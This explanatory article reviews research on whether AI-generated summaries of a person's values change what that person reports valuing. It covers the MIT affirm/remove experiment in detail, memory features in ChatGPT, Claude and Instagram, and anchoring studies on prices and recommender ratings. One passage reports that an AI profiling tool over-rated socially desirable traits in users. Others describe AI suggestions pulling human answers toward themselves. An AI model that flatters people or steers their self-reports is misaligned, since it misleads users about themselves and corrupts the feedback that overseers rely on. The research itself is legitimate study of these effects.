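# Whether Showing People an AI's Summary of Their Values Changes What They Report Valuing

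## What a value summary is and how it could change an answer

A value summary is a computer system's description of what a person values or prefers, shown to that person. Chatbots, social media apps and experimental tools now build these summaries from people's past choices and conversations, and many invite people to confirm, edit or delete them. A person's reply may correct the summary or repeat what it just suggested, and few experiments have measured how often people repeat it.

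In an invented example, a woman works through a few moral dilemmas on a screen. In one she chooses to spend a religious holiday with her parents rather than go away with friends, and in another she advises a cousin to keep the family's wedding customs. The system then displays an inference, which is a single statement within a value summary. It reads "You value tradition", and she can click "affirm" or "remove". She clicks "affirm". In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people affirm or remove inferences in this way. Their software drew ten dimensions from a collection of everyday dilemmas, and one of them was "tradition adherence".

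The system records the same click whatever her reason for agreeing. She may have long known that tradition matters to her, or she may have recognised it when she read the sentence, having never put it into words. She may have had no view and found agreeing easier than objecting. Or she may have read the sentence as a fair account of the two choices she had just made, without thinking about her life in general.

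Asking her makes sense because a few choices are not enough to identify a value. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that any two options differ in many ways. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably liked the small classes and did not care that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet, yet a standard statistical model of choice treats both differences as equally plausible causes. The woman's holiday with her parents could likewise reflect a love of tradition, loyalty to them, or a shortage of money. Her reply can show which explanation is right only if it depends more on her values than on what the screen displayed.

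### Preferences, values and ways of asking

A preference is a ranking of options. A person prefers A to B if, in given circumstances, she would want A rather than B. A value is a broader and more lasting standard, such as privacy, honesty or tradition, that she uses to judge many different options. Her preferences don't always show what she values. She may prefer a village wedding because it is cheap, or marry in a city registry office even though she cares a great deal about tradition. Telling someone "You value tradition" therefore goes well beyond describing the choices it is based on.

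Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what a person wants or values, through questions, choices or conversation. It can produce a stated preference, which is what the person reports when asked, or a revealed preference, which an observer infers from the person's choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants named urgency as the main factor in deciding which emails they wanted an AI to help with, but urgency did not predict their choices at all. The paper attributes this mismatch to urgent emails coming easily to mind and to urgency being a respectable reason for wanting help.

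*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compared how important people said each feature of a decision was to them with its importance in a model of their choices. Even the participants with the most stable answers reported more features as relevant than they seemed to use. So when a summary built from choices differs from a person's self-description, the difference alone does not show which is wrong. A person who revises her self-description to match the summary may be correcting a mistake.

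A preference is discovered when a person already had it before being asked and the question helps them recognize it. On this view, their report can be right or wrong, and a clumsy first answer can be replaced by a better one. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, describe people who ask for "funny posts" or "important news" because those phrases come to mind most easily, and who find out what they want only when they see a post they feel strongly about. Librarians make a similar assumption when they treat a reader's first request as provisional and ask about the need behind it.

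A preference is constructed when the person forms it while being asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. The person has no earlier answer to retrieve, and a different question might have produced a different preference. Popowski and colleagues also allow that people designing a feed for entertainment may have no fixed need to satisfy and may drift from their first intentions as they go. Whether a constructed answer can be mistaken is disputed. The difference matters in practice for the woman in the example because, if she had no settled view of tradition, she would form one partly from the sentence on the screen.

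### The effect, and why it takes two groups to see it

The effect in question is the difference between what the same person would report with the summary and what she would report without it, at the same moment and with everything else equal:

effect = report with the summary − report without the summary

If a person would rate the importance of tradition at 6 out of 7 after reading the summary and at 4 without reading it, the summary's effect on her rating is 2 points. The report has to be something she could give in both situations, such as a rating that everyone gives or a later choice. Clicking "affirm" doesn't qualify, because without the summary she would have no inference to affirm.

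Nobody can observe both terms of that subtraction, because once she has read the summary, she can't answer as someone who hasn't. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) shows why asking her before and after doesn't solve this. Twenty people from one organisation rated their own communication style, then saw an AI's ratings of them beside their own. The AI based its ratings on their workplace communication and showed supporting excerpts from their conversations. The review led participants to recalibrate their self-ratings.

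The excerpts may have reminded participants of how they behave. But the screen also marked every disagreement of two points or more in red and displayed a percentage of agreement, which could make a gap look like a mistake to correct. Some ratings might have changed on a second look anyway, but everyone saw the AI's ratings, so there was no comparison group to measure how much. The researchers were mainly testing the quality of the profiles, and they also found that the model over-rated socially desirable traits, so a rating that moved toward the AI's did not necessarily become more accurate.

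The experimenter randomly assigns who sees the summary, so apart from seeing it, the two groups differ only by chance. The mean report of the no-feedback condition, the group that answers without seeing any inference about itself, therefore estimates what the other group would have reported on average without the summary. The difference between the two means estimates the summary's average effect, but not its effect on any one person.

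Popowski and colleagues used this logic in a study of 400 people. Everyone first wrote a description of the social media feed they wanted. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to an interview with an AI agent or to a second attempt with similar written instructions but no interviewer. Of the people interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, and 29 per cent preferred the earlier one. Preferences split almost evenly in the group without an interviewer, so a second attempt does not by itself explain the gain. An interview that offers suggestions differs from a summary of someone's values, so the result applies to value summaries only by analogy.

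Comparing average ratings can also miss a real effect. Suppose the system tells half of its users that they value tradition and the other half that they do not. If each half moves toward what it read, the shifts can cancel out and leave the average unchanged. A better design is to have the system write a summary for everyone, show a random half of users their own summaries, and compare how closely the reports in each group match the summaries. If the match is closer among users who saw their summaries, then seeing them moved the users' reports toward what the summaries said.

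That pull may still combine two effects. Discovery is a change that brings a report closer to what the person already valued, or would value on reflection, independently of the suggestion. The suggestion effect is the part of a change that depends on the content of the summary, whether or not it was true of the person. Both push in the same direction when the summary is accurate, so experimenters sometimes use a false one to separate them. They present this sham summary as the person's own but have taken it from someone else, generated it at random or reversed it.

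### Five routes from summary to report

Suppose the system describes a person who cares little for tradition as someone who values it highly. A summary could change what a person reports valuing in at least five ways, and these lead to different predictions about this case.

The summary may remind a person of something she had overlooked, or inform her of something about her own conduct that she had not noticed. A woman reads "You value tradition", remembers that she has cooked her grandmother's dishes every New Year for twenty years, and raises her rating from 4 to 6. This is how a summary would help someone discover what she values. If the summary is false, she should remember little that supports it, remove the inference, and leave her rating unchanged. But almost anyone can recall some traditional act when prompted to look for one, so a small shift toward a false summary could still come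 from an honest search of memory.

*Anchoring* pulls a person's rating of a value toward a rating they were shown beforehand. For example, a man who would have rated tradition 3 out of 7 might choose 5 if the slider is already set at 6. An inaccurate starting rating should influence answers as an accurate one does, lowering them if it is too low and raising them if it is too high. Because anchoring requires a starting rating, it should matter more when the system pre-selects a point on a scale than when the person can only affirm or remove a sentence.

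*Acquiescence* is some people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. A tired participant might click "affirm" under "You value tradition" and would have clicked it just as readily under "You value breaking with tradition". If acquiescence explains the effect, endorsement (judging a summary or prediction accurate) should be as common for the false summary as for a true one, and answers to a question with no "agree" option should not change.

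Acquiescence can also make a system look more accurate than it is when researchers test it. *Value Faces* (2026) tested AI-inferred value profiles with ten statements like "I show more [Value A] toward [Context X] than [Context Y]", which participants rated on a five-point agreement scale. A habit of agreeing would raise the scores unless some statements contradicted the inferred differences. However, the paper's main evidence is its report that participants' answers tracked the size and direction of those differences. This is stronger evidence than a count of agreements because someone who agreed equally with every statement would not produce that pattern.

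The Barnum effect is people's tendency to accept a description as personally accurate even when it would fit almost anyone. A reader may find "You respect tradition but like to make up your own mind" strikingly accurate, but so would most of her neighbours. People will therefore probably accept a false summary, such as one based on a stranger's values, if it is vague enough, but most will probably reject a specific one like "You would give up a promotion to keep a family ritual." The Barnum effect can explain why someone endorses a summary, but another explanation is needed for why she would then rate tradition differently.

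*Consistency.* People may want their later answers to fit a description of themselves that they have accepted. For example, a man who agrees with the summary "You value tradition" in the morning might pick the traditional option in an afternoon dilemma because he now thinks of himself as someone who values tradition. A false summary should have no effect on people who reject it, but in people who accept it, the effect should continue after they stop seeing the summary and spread to related questions. This makes the system harder to test, because later choices that match the summary will seem to confirm that the inference was right from the start, even if the summary caused them.

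These routes can also combine. A person may click to agree with the summary out of acquiescence, and may then give matching answers a week later out of a wish to be consistent.

### Products that show people an inferred profile

Several widely used products now show users something like a value summary, though it mostly contains facts, habits and interests rather than values. ChatGPT's summary draws on a background process that gathers information from many past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of the current version, describes a page where users can review the highlights and correct or dismiss details. The technology site Thurrott dates the summary to 4 June 2026. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* notes that the memory now includes things the system has inferred as well as things the user stated.

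OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says users can type a correction, highlight a passage and correct it, or choose "Don't mention this again", which reduces later references without deleting the source. It also says the summary may omit details, so someone who approves every line of the summary may not have approved everything that shapes the chatbot's replies.

The older version of ChatGPT's memory, a list of separate entries, gives some idea of what such profiles contain. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries from the donated histories of 80 users. About 52 per cent contained psychological information, such as desires and beliefs, and the researchers classed values as beliefs. About 96 per cent followed messages in which the researchers detected no request to remember anything, but they searched for trigger terms such as "remember" and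 "save" and may have missed requests worded differently. They judged 84 per cent of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had written, but an entry can be faithful to a conversation and still overstate how much the person cares about something.

Anthropic's Claude has moved away from a single summary. It now updates its memory topic by topic during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. The change came with an extension of the feature that TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) dates to 25 August. Users can open, edit or delete each topic in the settings. An older version for Enterprise customers still writes one synthesis and updates it every 24 hours, according to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The new memory leaves out religious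 beliefs, politics and other sensitive subjects unless the user opts in, so it probably omits some of the inferences closest to a person's values.

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" summarizes a user's interests, such as running or street style. It launched for Reels, the app's short videos, in the United States in December 2025, and since June 2026 it has covered Reels, the main feed and Explore worldwide in English. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes an AI-generated summary of the topics behind a user's recommendations, which the user can adjust by asking for more or less of a topic or adding a new one. Users can also share their list of interests with followers, and the wish for consistency is likely to be strong when the list is public.

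Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* says that Instagram creates the initial list from people's activity in the app, and predicts that hardly anyone will bother to change it. If that is right, Instagram shouldn't assume that people who leave the list unchanged agree with it.

The evaluations in OpenAI's announcement test whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows people's preferences and keeps its information current. These all concern the quality of its replies. To learn whether the summary changes the people who read it, a company would have to write one for every user, withhold it from a random share of them, and later ask both groups the same questions.

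## An MIT experiment in which people affirm, remove or adjust a model's inferences

In two studies, one on moral dilemmas and one on movies, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas randomly assigned 899 people either to see inferences about themselves or to see none, and everyone made 20 choices. This design has most of what is needed to test whether seeing the inferences changed people. But the researchers wanted to find out whether people's corrections help a model predict their choices, so their main tests compare one model with another. How much we can learn from the results about changes in people depends on how the software turned a choice into a sentence about the person.

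### Predicting choices from weights

The researchers started from the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score and treats the higher-scoring option as the likelier choice. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, write it like this:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(θ·φ(A) − θ·φ(B))

Here φ(A) is a list of numbers describing option A, and θ is a list of weights describing the person. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the option's score. The function σ converts the difference between two options' scores into the probability that the person chooses A. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if A's score is higher by 1, it is about 73 per cent. Fitting the model to someone means finding the weights that make their actual choices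 most probable.

In the MIT study, the numbers came from an encoder, a program that turns a text into 4,096 numbers. Twenty choices are too few to determine 4,096 weights, and people couldn't confirm or deny a weight on a number that has no name. Wojtowicz and colleagues dealt with both problems by describing each option along ten dimensions with plain English names.

### Where the ten dimensions came from

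The researchers used a language model to name the dimensions. They drew 100 pairs of options from each collection and prompted the model for five reasons why someone might choose each option, or about a thousand reasons per collection. They then had it merge these into roughly fifty recurring themes and condense the themes into dimensions, each with a description of its low and high ends. For example, the high end of "tradition adherence" covers actions that fit established norms, values and customs.

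The researchers then linked each name to the encoder's numbers. The language model compared pairs of options and picked the one with more of the named quality. It compared every pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers discarded choices that changed with the order. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the remaining choices to give each option a score, then used regression to find the direction in the encoder's numbers that best tracked those scores. They started with a larger pool of dimensions and kept the ten along which the options varied most.

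For the dilemmas, the ten dimensions were moral integrity, social harmony, informality, tradition adherence, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and structure preference. The movie dimensions included emotional depth, humor intensity, suspense and family-friendly content. In each domain, the ten dimensions account for about 15 per cent of the variation among the encoder's representations of the options. This is roughly half of what the best possible ten directions would capture, but the named dimensions predicted people's choices at least as well.

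Participants supplied none of the reasons behind the list. Someone who decided the dilemmas out of loyalty or mercy would find neither word in her summary and could only accept or reject what the list offered instead.

### How a click became an inference

On each trial of the dilemmas study, people saw two actions and answered "Which action is more ethical or understandable?" In the movies study, they picked which of two movies they would rather watch at that moment. The software measured the gap between the two options on each dimension. For the groups that saw inferences, it then displayed the three dimensions with the largest gaps, adjusted for how much options vary on each dimension.

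The direction and size of the gap determined the wording. If a woman chose an action that was far more traditional than the alternative, she read "You prioritize Tradition Adherence". If the gap was smaller, she read "value" instead of "prioritize". The remaining levels were "are neutral about", "underweight" and "downplay", and the movies study used five similar levels from "love" to "prefer to skip". The researchers set the boundaries so that each level covered about a fifth of the gaps in the pool of possible trials.

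Each inference therefore describes one choice, although it reads like a description of the person. A participant who picks a very traditional action on one trial and a very untraditional one on the next can see an inference that she prioritizes tradition, then one that she downplays it. She could honestly affirm both if she reads each as describing the choice she just made. The question adds to the ambiguity because she may find an action understandable without sharing the value behind it.

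People in the affirm/remove condition could keep or delete each inference. People in the level-adjustment condition saw the same level highlighted and could change it to any of the other four. Only level adjustment let people report that the software had identified the right dimension but the wrong strength or direction.

### From responses to an estimate

The software gave each level a number, with "are neutral about" at exactly zero and the levels above and below it mirroring each other. An affirmed inference contributed the number for its level, a removed one contributed zero, and an adjusted one contributed the number for the new level. For each dimension *k*, the software averaged these contributions over the trials that displayed it:

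raw prior for *k* = sum of contributions for *k* ÷ number of trials that displayed *k*

Suppose, for illustration, that "prioritize" is worth +0.9, "value" +0.4 and "underweight" −0.4 (the real values differed by dimension). Tradition appears on four trials, and the software proposes +0.9, +0.4, −0.4 and +0.9. The result depends on what the woman does with the third inference, "You underweight Tradition Adherence".

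| Response to the third inference | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms it | +0.9 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.9 | 0.45 |
| Removes it | +0.9 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.9 | 0.55 |
| Adjusts it to "value" | +0.9 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.9 | 0.65 |

A removed inference stays in the average, so removing it has the same effect as declaring oneself neutral. If the woman removed the second inference because "value" was too weak a word for her, her average would fall from 0.45 to 0.35, even though she meant to express a stronger value.

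The averages are on a different scale from the weights in the choice model. The software therefore first fitted the model to the choices alone and then stretched or shrank the whole set of averages until its overall length matched that of the fitted weights:

prior θ̄ = raw prior × (length of the choices-only weights ÷ length of the raw prior)

This rescaling can lower the estimate for a dimension the person didn't adjust. Suppose privacy is the only other dimension with a non-zero average, at 0.45, and the choices-only weights have length 2. If the woman affirms everything, the prior is about 1.41 for both tradition and privacy. If she adjusts the third tradition inference to "value", the prior becomes 1.64 for tradition and 1.14 for privacy. Her estimated concern for privacy drops because the rescaling preserves only the proportions between dimensions.

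Finally, the software fitted the choice model again while pulling the weights toward the prior. In the usual quadratic form, and leaving out constant factors, the final estimate is the θ that minimises

(misfit to the 20 choices) + μ × (distance from θ to θ̄)² + λ × (length of θ)²

The misfit is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the person's choices. The number μ controls how much the feedback counts. When μ is zero, the estimate ignores the feedback, and when μ is high, the estimate stays close to the prior whatever the choices were. The number λ discourages extreme weights, which can easily arise when a model is fitted to only 20 choices.

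### The two studies and their results

Wojtowicz and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The dilemmas study had 450 participants and the movies study 449, with about 150 in each of three conditions: no feedback, affirm/remove and level adjustment. The median session took 14 minutes for dilemmas and 10 for movies.

The researchers measured held-out accuracy by leaving out each choice in turn, fitting the model to the other 19 and checking whether it predicted the one left out. In the two feedback conditions, they compared a model that used the person's responses with one that used only her choices, both with the same ten dimensions. To choose μ, λ and the numbers for the levels, they searched for good settings on four-fifths of the participants and scored the result on the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different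 fifth each time until they had scored everyone.

In the no-feedback condition, using the named dimensions instead of ten random directions raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on movies. These large gains show that the named dimensions help a model learn from choices even without feedback.

After the 20 choices, people also compared two bar charts summarizing their preferences and marked on a six-point scale which felt more accurate. They then rated the accuracy of two predicted choices, one from each model, on another six-point scale. The table gives results for the feedback conditions. Positive numbers favour the model that used feedback, and accuracy gains are in percentage points.

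| Study and condition | Accuracy gain, tuned settings | Accuracy gain, live settings | Preference for its summary | Higher rating of its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm/remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, level adjustment | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Movies, affirm/remove | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Movies, level adjustment | +2.6 | +0.5 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

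At the tuned settings, feedback improved accuracy in every case except affirm/remove on movies, where the small drop could easily be chance. With 20 choices per person, each choice is worth 5 percentage points, so a gain of 4.5 points means the model predicted roughly one more choice correctly per person, and a gain of 2.3 means about one more for every two people.

Affirm/remove did better than level adjustment on dilemmas, by 2.2 points, and worse on movies, by 3.3 points. The effect sizes in the paper imply a standard error of about 1.5 points for the dilemma difference, so chance could explain it. Chance is a less likely explanation for the movie difference, which is nearly three times its standard error. The pre-registered hypotheses did not include either comparison.

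The software used the live settings during the sessions. The researchers had to choose these settings before they had any data, and they chose ones that would produce cautious summaries. At those settings the gains are smaller, and only the gain from affirm/remove on dilemmas is statistically reliable. Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that the live settings gave the feedback too much weight. They recommend a pilot of about 50 people before anyone uses the method in a new domain.

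The tuned gain of 4.5 points also calls for some caution, because part of it may come from a weaker choices-only model. In a separate sweep, the researchers held λ at 0.01 and varied the other settings. Affirm/remove on dilemmas gained only 2.5 points at the best combination, even though they picked and scored that combination on the same people, which inflates the result. The search that produced the 4.5 could also vary λ, and it nearly always selected 0.001. If both models shared that λ, the smaller value left the choices-only model freer to fit quirks in 19 choices, which may have made it less accurate. Each model's accuracy at the tuned settings would show how much this contributed to the larger gain.

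### Preferring a summary that predicts no better

People preferred the summary that used their feedback in all four cases, including affirm/remove on movies, where feedback did not improve accuracy. Wojtowicz and colleagues note this gap between preference and accuracy. The gap looks wider at the live settings, which produced the summaries people judged. At those settings, three of the four cases lack a reliable accuracy gain, and the two strongest preferences, both on movies, go with accuracy gains of 0.1 and 0.5 points.

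One explanation is that the software drew the preferred summary partly from levels the person had accepted a few minutes earlier, and the live settings gave those levels a lot of weight. A man who has clicked "affirm" under "You love Humor Intensity" six times will probably recognise a chart with humor at the top, whether he loves comedies or simply agreed each time. His endorsement of the chart is therefore not an independent check on his earlier clicks.

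A more favourable reading is that a summary could describe people better without better predicting their 20 choices between movies, because they know things about their taste that those choices may never reveal. The researchers suggest that people find movie preferences easier to put into words than moral ones, which would fit the stronger preferences on movies. If so, feedback should also help prediction more on movies, but at the tuned settings level adjustment helped only slightly more on movies and affirm/remove helped no more.

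People can also sincerely accept a general statement that predicts their choices badly. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had people explain to a model which email addresses a website should accept. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. The participant probably meant the rule but had not thought of every case. Someone who affirms "You like Suspense" may likewise be thinking of a few favourite thrillers and pass over most other suspenseful movies.

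The ratings of predicted choices are less prone to the recognition problem, because they concern specific pairs and the software prioritized pairs the person had not seen. People rated the feedback model's predictions higher in all four cases. But each person rated only one prediction from each model, on different pairs, and the software looked for pairs on which the models disagreed, which can make a small difference between them look large. The predicted option was also highlighted when people gave their rating, which may have shifted their view of the pair toward it, much as a displayed number can anchor a rating. Asking people to choose before showing them the prediction would avoid this.

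The no-feedback condition shows that ratings can follow accuracy when people have accepted no inferences. Participants rated predictions from the named dimensions higher than those from random directions, by 1.46 points on dilemmas and 2.17 on movies, and the named dimensions were clearly more accurate. The researchers did not test which summaries this group preferred. A follow-up study could offer people who have accepted nothing the same pair of summaries, one of them built as though they had affirmed every inference. If they preferred that one too, its appeal to them could not come from recognising their own answers.

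### The person who affirms everything

If a participant clicks "affirm" under all 60 inferences, her clicks add no information about her, because the software derived every inference from her choices and could have computed her prior without asking her. The model that uses her feedback may still predict her choices better than the choices-only model, because the two models process the same choices differently.

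Twenty choices are few for estimating ten weights, so a single choice can change the fitted weights a lot. Pulling the weights toward the prior can reduce these changes. The prior is an average that uses only the three largest gaps on each trial, so it is a cruder but possibly more stable estimate. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that feedback helped most when the model was fitted to few choices, and that the two models converged as choices accumulated. Useful answers from participants would produce this pattern, but so would a more stable calculation, because stability also matters most when data are scarce.

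An "affirm everything" baseline would separate the two. The analyst computes each person's prior as though she had affirmed every inference, refits the model and measures its accuracy. The total gain then splits into two parts:

total gain = (affirm-everything accuracy − choices-only accuracy) + (accuracy with real responses − affirm-everything accuracy)

In an invented example, the choices-only model is right 60 per cent of the time, the affirm-everything model 63 per cent and the model with people's real responses 64.5 per cent. The total gain matches the 4.5 points in the dilemmas study, but here 3 points would come from the calculation and only 1.5 from people's responses to the inferences. For level adjustment, the equivalent baseline leaves every highlighted level unchanged.

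An analyst can run the same calculation for people in the no-feedback condition. Their choices determine the inferences they would have seen, so the analyst can build a prior for these people and test whether it improves accuracy. Any improvement must come from the calculation, since nobody in that group responded to an inference.

The baseline would also help with a possible flaw in the accuracy test. The levels on each trial come from the choice made on that trial. When the software hides a choice in order to predict it, it must also drop that trial's three inferences from the prior, or the hidden choice will leak into the prediction. The released code would show whether it does this. If there were a leak, the affirm-everything model would share it, so much of the distortion would cancel out when that model is compared with people's real responses.

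How much people could have contributed depends on how often they disagreed with the model's inferences. If someone removes only 3 of 60 inferences, the prior still depends almost entirely on her choices, whereas removing 25 would add a good deal of information. Wojtowicz and colleagues appear not to report how often people affirmed, removed or adjusted inferences.

A high affirmation rate would be hard to interpret on its own. People might affirm inferences out of a habit of agreeing, or because many of the inferences correctly describe the choices they just made. Contradictory inferences would be more informative. If the software told a woman on one trial that she prioritizes tradition and on another that she downplays it, an analyst could check whether she affirmed both. If she repeatedly affirmed such pairs, she was either agreeing by habit or treating each inference as a description of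 a single choice. Either way, the average of her responses would be a poor measure of what she values in general.

### Whether the inferences changed later choices

The accuracy tests can't show whether the inferences influenced people, because each test compares two models of the same person in the same condition. In the feedback conditions, both models learn from choices the person made while seeing inferences after every trial, so neither represents what that person would have chosen without them.

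The choices held out from the model have the same problem, because each participant made them in the same session as the others. Before her last dilemma, she had responded to 57 inferences about herself. If she made later choices to stay consistent with the inferences she had affirmed, her feedback would predict those choices well partly because it had helped cause them.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found this kind of circularity in another task. The researchers asked 410 people to label texts where several answers could be reasonable, and showed some of them a language model's suggested labels first. Those people often took the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. The suggestions did not make them faster, but did make them more confident. Language models scored significantly higher when graded against the resulting labels,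 so a model can score well against human answers that it helped to shape. Labelling a text differs from reporting one's own values, however, and the MIT participants saw inferences about their earlier choices, not suggested answers to the next one.

An earlier study by Li and colleagues, which shares an author, Jacob Andreas, with the MIT experiment, provides some evidence on the other side. A language model questioned people for five minutes about their reading tastes, about email addresses or about when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Other participants wrote a short description of their preferences without talking to a model. Everyone then answered the same test questions. The shares of "yes" answers were similar in the two groups, and the researchers concluded that the conversations had not shifted people's preferences.

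This is the between-group comparison that the MIT accuracy tests lack, but it could easily miss a moderate effect. Each method had only 20 to 30 participants per topic, and with 25 people the share of "yes" answers has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. The plot shows only group averages, so shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. The model also mostly asked questions, rather than presenting people with a list of statements about what they value and inviting them to agree.

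Wojtowicz and colleagues also ran their procedure on simulated participants, 50 per condition. Each had fixed weights on two or three dimensions, made noisy choices and gave truthful feedback with a 10 per cent chance of error on each inference. Affirm/remove raised accuracy by 3.7 points on dilemmas and level adjustment by 5.7, while each raised it by 1.2 on movies. Because the simulated participants' weights couldn't change, these gains show that feedback can improve predictions without influencing anyone. They don't rule out the possibility that the real participants' gains came from influence.

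The simulated gains were larger than the human ones, especially for level adjustment on dilemmas. The researchers suggest that real people may over-report or under-report certain dimensions, or that the gap may arise because the simulation used the live settings while the human gain of 2.3 came from tuned settings. But the human gain at the live settings was only 1.1, so matching the settings widens the gap. Over-reporting could still contribute to the gap, as could people leaving many of the highlighted levels unchanged, whereas simulated participants nearly always reported their true level. Adding simulated participants who affirm everything would be easy and would show how much accuracy the calculation gains by itself.

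### What the no-feedback condition can show

The researchers could have compared choices across the three conditions, since every group made 20 choices and participants were randomly assigned to see inferences or not. They appear not to have published a statistical comparison, but they do plot how accurately the choices-only model predicts people's choices in each condition. These plots are relevant because, if inferences push people to choose consistently with what they have accepted, the model should predict the feedback groups better than the no-feedback group.

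Even the no-feedback group was exposed to the model's scores, because everyone completed five practice trials before the main task. Each trial showed one dimension with its definition and asked which of two options had more of it. The software then marked the answer right or wrong according to the language model's scores. All three groups therefore practised judging options in the system's terms. If learning the phrase "tradition adherence" makes people weigh tradition more heavily, it would do so in every group, and comparing the groups would not detect it. The comparison can measure only what the inferences add to the practice. Measuring the effect of the vocabulary would require a fourth group that makes the same choices without the practice trials.

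Wojtowicz and colleagues have released de-identified participant data from both studies, the gaps on each dimension for every trial, and their analysis code. They intend the release to reproduce all their tables and figures, so it should contain each person's choices and responses to the inferences. Those data would be enough to count affirmations, check for contradictory ones and compute the affirm-everything baseline in all three conditions.

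It would also allow a more direct test of influence, because an analyst can work out which inferences the software would have displayed for each choice in the no-feedback condition. Suppose we compare people whose first choice led to, or would have led to, the inference "You prioritize Tradition Adherence". If 68 per cent of those who saw the inference chose the more traditional action on later trials, compared with 60 per cent of those who saw nothing, then seeing inferences made people more consistent. These percentages are invented, and a real difference might be much smaller.

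The first choice is the cleanest starting point because people made it before seeing any inference. After that, the inferences may have affected people's choices and therefore which inferences they saw next, so the groups are no longer comparable trial by trial. But starting from the first choice uses only a small part of the data, and with about 150 people per condition, the test might miss a modest effect.

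Even a clear difference could have more than one cause. People who stop after every choice to consider three statements may think harder about their next choice, and so choose more consistently regardless of the statements' content. An accurate inference may also remind someone of a value she already held. Varying the content of the inferences, as experimenters do with sham summaries, would help distinguish these explanations.

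## Recommender systems that show a predicted rating before people give their own

For more than twenty years, researchers have varied what a system tells people about their own taste in films, television shows and jokes. The experimenter raises or lowers a predicted rating, such as 4.5 stars, and the system shows it to people before they give their own. These experiments can measure influence in a way that the MIT study could not. They build on earlier research into anchoring, including a set of experiments on prices.

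### Prices that follow an irrelevant number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) tested whether an irrelevant number could change what people would pay. In one experiment, as Ariely and colleagues later described it, they offered business students products worth $10 to $100, such as wine, chocolates, books and computer equipment. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named their own price for each one.

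Students whose numbers fell in the bottom fifth priced a bottle of Côtes du Rhône at $8.64 on average, and students in the top fifth priced it at $27.91. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, by the same researchers, reports these figures and notes that social security numbers are random, so the two groups should have had the same tastes and knowledge of wine. The class had 55 students, according to Ariely's account in *The Fallacy of Supply and Demand* (HuffPost), so each average comes from about 11 people, and the true gap could be a good deal smaller or larger.

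The prices were arbitrary but coherent. Once a student had priced one product, later prices reflected visible differences in quality and quantity. Ariely and colleagues warn that this pattern can look like the result of stable preferences. The same warning applies to value summaries, because a person's answers about tradition, privacy and thrift may fit together well even if the first answer came from the summary.

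*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, gives the reasoning behind the test: if people price things from constant underlying preferences, an irrelevant earlier question should make no difference. The size of the effect is less certain than the wine prices suggest, since Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) found a weaker one when they repeated the research.

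### Moving the prediction at random

Unlike a social security number, a predicted rating is relevant to how much a viewer will like something. If a system predicts 4 stars and the viewer then gives 4 stars, the system may have predicted her taste correctly or may have changed her answer. Comparing predictions with ratings can't show which happened, because the two numbers would match either way.

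Random displacement can. The experimenter takes the prediction and lets chance decide whether to raise it or lower it before displaying it. As with any random assignment, the two groups have the same tastes on average, so a difference between their average ratings must come from the display. Dividing it by the distance between the displays gives the size of the pull:

pull per star = (mean rating with high display − mean rating with low display) ÷ (high display − low display)

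The pull is 0 if people ignored the display and 1 if their own ratings moved as far as the displayed rating did. Researchers often call this kind of ratio an anchoring index.

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to re-rate films they had already rated. When users saw no prediction, their new ratings were highly consistent with their old ones. When the site showed a prediction set one point above or below a user's original rating, the new rating tended to move in the same direction. But the users were rating from memory, so the prediction may have changed their recollection of the film, or of their old rating, more than it changed their taste.

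In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues avoided this problem by having people rate something they had just watched or read. In one experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars, with half stars allowed. Most of them also saw a rating presented as the system's prediction for them, which the researchers had fixed at either 4.5 or 1.5 stars.

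| Prediction displayed | People | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5, before the episode | 31 | 3.48 |
| 4.5, after the episode | 28 | 3.43 |
| None | 29 | 3.22 |
| 4.5, before the episode, system described as tentative | 31 | 3.08 |
| 1.5, after the episode | 29 | 2.88 |
| 1.5, before the episode, system described as tentative | 29 | 2.83 |
| 1.5, before the episode | 29 | 2.78 |

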